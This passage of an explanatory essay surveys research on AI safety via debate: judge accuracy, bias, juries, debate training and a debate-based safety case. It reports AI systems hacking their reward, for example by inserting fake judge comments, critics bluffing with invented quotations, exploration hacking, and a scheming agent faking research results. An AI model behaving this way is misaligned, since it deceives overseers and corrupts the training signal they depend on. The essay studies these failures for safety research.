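The human gain from debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. Guessing between two options could easily produce 53 right answers out of 92. The debate group also happened to start ten percentage points below the consultancy group, and if its members had ignored the debate and guessed again, they would have gained about nine points on average. Still, judges corrected more mistakes than they introduced with debate, which they did not do with consultancy.

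More confident judges were right more often. Among people who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Developers might therefore get a better training signal by discarding less confident verdicts, though they would have fewer verdicts to use.

Results for AI judges varied by model: GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant, while Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly missed significance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too much weaker. That would fit what Kenton and colleagues found when they varied the judge's strength. But Carro and colleagues call the suggestion tentative, because they did not directly vary the gap between judge and debaters and because people and AI models differ in more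 than ability. The AI judges had also probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could add less.

### Random and systematic errors

Judges made mistakes in all of these experiments, but some kinds of mistake are more dangerous than others. If each judge is right 60% of the time and errs independently, a majority of three judges is right 65% of the time, a majority of seven 71%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cited when they asked whether teams would judge better than individuals.

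The theorem also works in reverse, so adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If a shared bias means that each judge is right only 40% of the time on some type of question, the majority of a seven-judge panel is right 29% of the time, and the majority of a 101-judge panel about 2%. Training has the same problem. Random errors average out over many debates, but training rewards any argument that reliably fools judges. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for a debater learning to win this way.

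*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style alone could change people's verdicts. Each of 369 people read one debate between language models about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for technical language. Honest and dishonest sides used these styles equally often, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from that of being right.

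Verdicts shifted towards the side using the style by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average may overstate how much such styles matter in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had already moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and none away from it. They also told the models which styles to use, so the experiment does not show that training would produce them. But a debater trained against human verdicts could look for much more effective tricks than these four.

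Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Of those, 48% voted for it, compared with 63% of everyone else. Recognising manipulation might protect a judge, but participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so those who had voted against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is the opposite of the 2018 pixel experiment, where moving second helped the honest player. However, there were only four stories, and the honest side always went first in the same two, which may have been easier.

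### Juries

In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues tested parts of the idea. Judges with different biases should be less likely to fall for the same argument, which brings a panel closer to the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes.

With human judges, confidence-weighted voting gave the best result in the study. Carro and colleagues grouped answers they had already collected and gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 43.1% to 62.5% under simple majority voting. Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, because individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after debate and combining their votes added only one to four points. Letting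 people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

The researchers varied diversity only among AI judges. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Panels of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Conformity was part of the problem with identical judges. In panels of three, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, but an incorrect one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

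These results favour diverse juries but leave the main claim untested. The diverse judges had different invented personas as well as different underlying models, so it is unclear which helped. Carro and colleagues did not try voting with diverse panels. Their debaters also defended fixed statements and had no chance to learn what would fool a particular jury, though such learning is the threat the proposal addresses.

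### Irving's reply

Irving regards human bias as a big issue for debate. In a forum comment, he describes debate as a shortcut through a very large set of human judgements, in which people would otherwise have to answer every question in every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, even that full process could reach an unsafe answer, whichever debate protocol is used. His example is safety research done by AI systems. Several organisations plan to check such research using scalable oversight, but people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

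He thinks some protocols could tolerate some types of bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AISI post that Irving helped write, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with any answers he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors within that limit.

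Like prover-estimator debate, this protocol favours stable arguments. If ε is 1%, Bob can change three of 300 study assessments, which is too few to overturn a two-thirds majority. In a 100-step proof he can change one step, which is enough to defeat the proof even if it is sound.

A more serious difficulty, according to the post, is deciding what the 1% is a percentage of. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that they nearly always get wrong. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. One reply suggested getting better answers from larger and more expert teams. Another option was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The safety margin would then depend on what keeps the system useful, not on how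 often people err.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Irving and colleagues argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgements on which training depends. Irving wants new experiments with human participants, and sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he considers most follow-up studies underpowered. He has praised Barnes's early experiments for setting a higher standard than some later ones. Her team aimed for more than 90% accuracy, while human judges in the later studies reached 84%, 88% and 57.6%. Those studies also used questions that a few quotations or short statements could settle, which gave a dishonest debater little chance to build an argument too long for anyone to check.

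## Experiments in training, and whether a trained debater is safe

The experiments with judges mostly used debates that had already finished. Irving's proposal is to train the debaters, using each verdict as a reward. It works only if this training improves the model's own answers.

A judge who does well on finished debates can still give bad rewards in training. Suppose one argument in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that always persuades the judge. The phrase can change the judge's measured accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a test on finished debates would probably miss it. But training reinforces whatever wins, so the phrase could spread until most arguments contain it and the verdicts no longer depend on who is right.

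### Early attempts

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described training versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward for an argument depended on how strongly the judge preferred the answer it defended. The judge learned from questions with known answers.

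Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but saw no arguments, stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. The gain therefore seems to have come from training the judge rather than the debaters.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate before a judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on earlier human verdicts and then left unchanged. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one to the end, and trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.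 Although the debaters' rewards never depended on the right answers, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. When the researchers trained consultants in a similar way, the judge's accuracy showed no trend.

They also compared debate with stronger forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
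|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side, neither seeing the other's arguments | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare the evidence for both answers. Debaters' replies to each other added little, and one-turn debates were as accurate as two-turn debates. This fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, which relied on debaters exposing each other's errors.

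Training against an opponent may still have affected what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with a different judge, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks specific to the training judge.

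Both experiments measured the judge's accuracy, not whether debate training made the model's own answers better.

### Training a model to solve problems

Kenton and colleagues measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

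Each debate has three moves:

1. Alice reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, played by the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The baseline has no Bob, and the judge votes on Alice's solution alone. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to estimate the best result they could expect. In the other two conditions they used the true answers only to measure progress.

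| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that the estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

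The results after the peak matter more. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking, whereas with debate accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much more useful than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

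The judge's reliability followed the same pattern, falling steadily in the baseline and holding up for much longer with debate. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. The coefficient is more sensitive than accuracy to a judge that approves almost everything. For example, a judge that reads 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, and approves 65 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, has an accuracy of 80% and a coefficient of 0.49. If Alice then learns to get nearly everything approved, so that the judge passes all 70 right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 73% but the coefficient falls to 0.27.

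Baseline Alice used crude tricks, inserting comments into her solutions that were written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these habits in debate, although she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

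Part of the difference in timing could come from the training settings. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. A slower learner would also take longer to discover the judge's weaknesses, but that would not easily explain the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

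The results also showed no clear cycles, which bears on the worry that debaters would keep switching between strategies. Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Both players improved early in training and then levelled off.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob's results were less reassuring. In early runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. The main experiments therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way. The drawback of the cap is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

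Even with the cap, Bob did not become honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and to put the truth ahead of winning. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he learned to complain about skipped steps and ambiguous wording. He behaved the same way when his instructions simply told him to argue against Alice, so the reward had overridden the request for honesty.

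Training also overcame the researchers' instruction to Alice to give wrong answers. She returned to about the usual peak accuracy, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has already learned.

In another test they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge, even though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had found no benefit from rebuttals in debates without training, so rebuttals may matter mainly when players are learning to exploit a weak judge.

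Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, with less reassuring results. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than in training without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it would agree with the solution and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

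A solver can improve even while the judge becomes less reliable. The training compared several attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above average. If correct solutions win 10% of the time and wrong ones 2%, the solver still learns to prefer correct ones. If the critic became persuasive enough to win every time, this difference could disappear, and a developer who didn't have the correct answers would have trouble noticing.

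Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the models had left to learn. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their own model still had to learn to solve the problems and criticise solutions. But the word cap looks at least as important, because the other team's critics could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic dominate when they set no word limit.

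Researchers also disagree on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic, Bob, has to learn alongside Alice. They also cite an experiment that imitated training by generating many candidate solutions and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. The experiment used only ten programming questions, so it is weak evidence against training the critic.

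All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion when the question is about values or open-ended research. Their setup may also make debate look worse, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. After Bob exposed a real flaw, the judge might still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was wrong.

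Prover-estimator debate has had less encouraging results in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report that the incentives went wrong even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### What a safety case would need

Better answers to mathematics problems do not make a model safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. Irving is one of the co-authors. They imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent to do AI research, and they ask how the company could argue that the agent will not sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The argument has four claims:

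| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can. | Evidence that the agent is not holding back strategies that would earn more reward |
| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time. | A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, stable arguments, and human judges without large systematic errors |
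| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use. | Continued debate training during deployment |
| Errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster. | A setting in which serious harm takes many bad actions |

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. At its best, Kenton and colleagues' model still got about a quarter of new problems wrong, so it would fail the second claim even if most of those errors came from lack of skill rather than deception.

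For the third claim, debates continue while the agent works. Two copies of the agent argue over whether each action is the right next step, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts. This continued training is meant to deal with an agent that behaves well in training and differently afterwards.

The fourth claim depends on how the company sets up the work. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A separately trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

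Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% of them, or ten, are bad. Buhl and colleagues assume that a scheming agent would make each bad action as harmful as possible, so the claim holds only if sabotage takes clearly more than ten. It also fails if the agent can coordinate across runs, because small acts of sabotage could then accumulate.

The argument doesn't cover settings where one bad action could be catastrophic, which is where Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous systems to operate. They still see value in the sketch, because developers might use early systems under tight restrictions to do the safety research that later systems require.

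### Strategies that training never sees

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap. A debater might, for example, be able to make a strong counterargument but never do so, perhaps because it would alert people to something. If both debaters are copies of one model, both may avoid the same argument. Their win rates would then level off just as if they had found their best strategies.

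Kenton and colleagues compared earlier and later players from a single training run, so their comparison could not detect a strategy that none of those players tried.

Buhl and colleagues propose several checks. A developer could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Bob cannot reduce her reward, that is some evidence that she has not been holding back, though Bob might hold back too. A developer could also sample many responses from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should find, or study the debater's internal workings for signs that it is avoiding something. Nobody yet knows how to turn any of these checks into a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues are still optimistic, because whether a model is giving up reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming.

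### From honest answers to an honest system

A model may answer honestly in training only because honesty earns reward, and its answers would look the same if it had a lasting preference for honesty. The safety case therefore relies on continuing to reward honesty during deployment, which works only as long as the judges can detect dishonesty and the model cannot interfere with its own training.

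True answers can also mislead. A research paper could leave out the result that matters without making a false statement, and a debate about whether its claims are false would not reveal the omission. Buhl and colleagues suggest also debating the actions that went into the paper, but concede that a series of individually harmless choices could still do damage. They list the step from honest answers to well-intentioned actions as an open problem.

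Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has asked whether a model that solves scientific problems does so with "a little goal-oriented mind" inside it, working backwards from its goals as people do. He raised this concern in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a written discussion with Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's training study. If a model does contain such a mind, training on debate verdicts would shape how that mind argues, but its goals could still differ from the ones its developers wanted.

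Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) transcribed the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving used a hand signal to show that he strongly disagreed. They disagree about how hard superalignment is as a whole, so better results from debate training would not settle the dispute.

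Irving's optimism doesn't depend on debate being enough on its own. He and his co-authors conclude that their safety case "is not strong with current techniques." They recommend combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of how the model behaves when it has a chance to do harm, and studies of its internal workings. They also suggest learning theory, one of the subjects Resolution plans to work on, might help show whether training reaches the right equilibrium.
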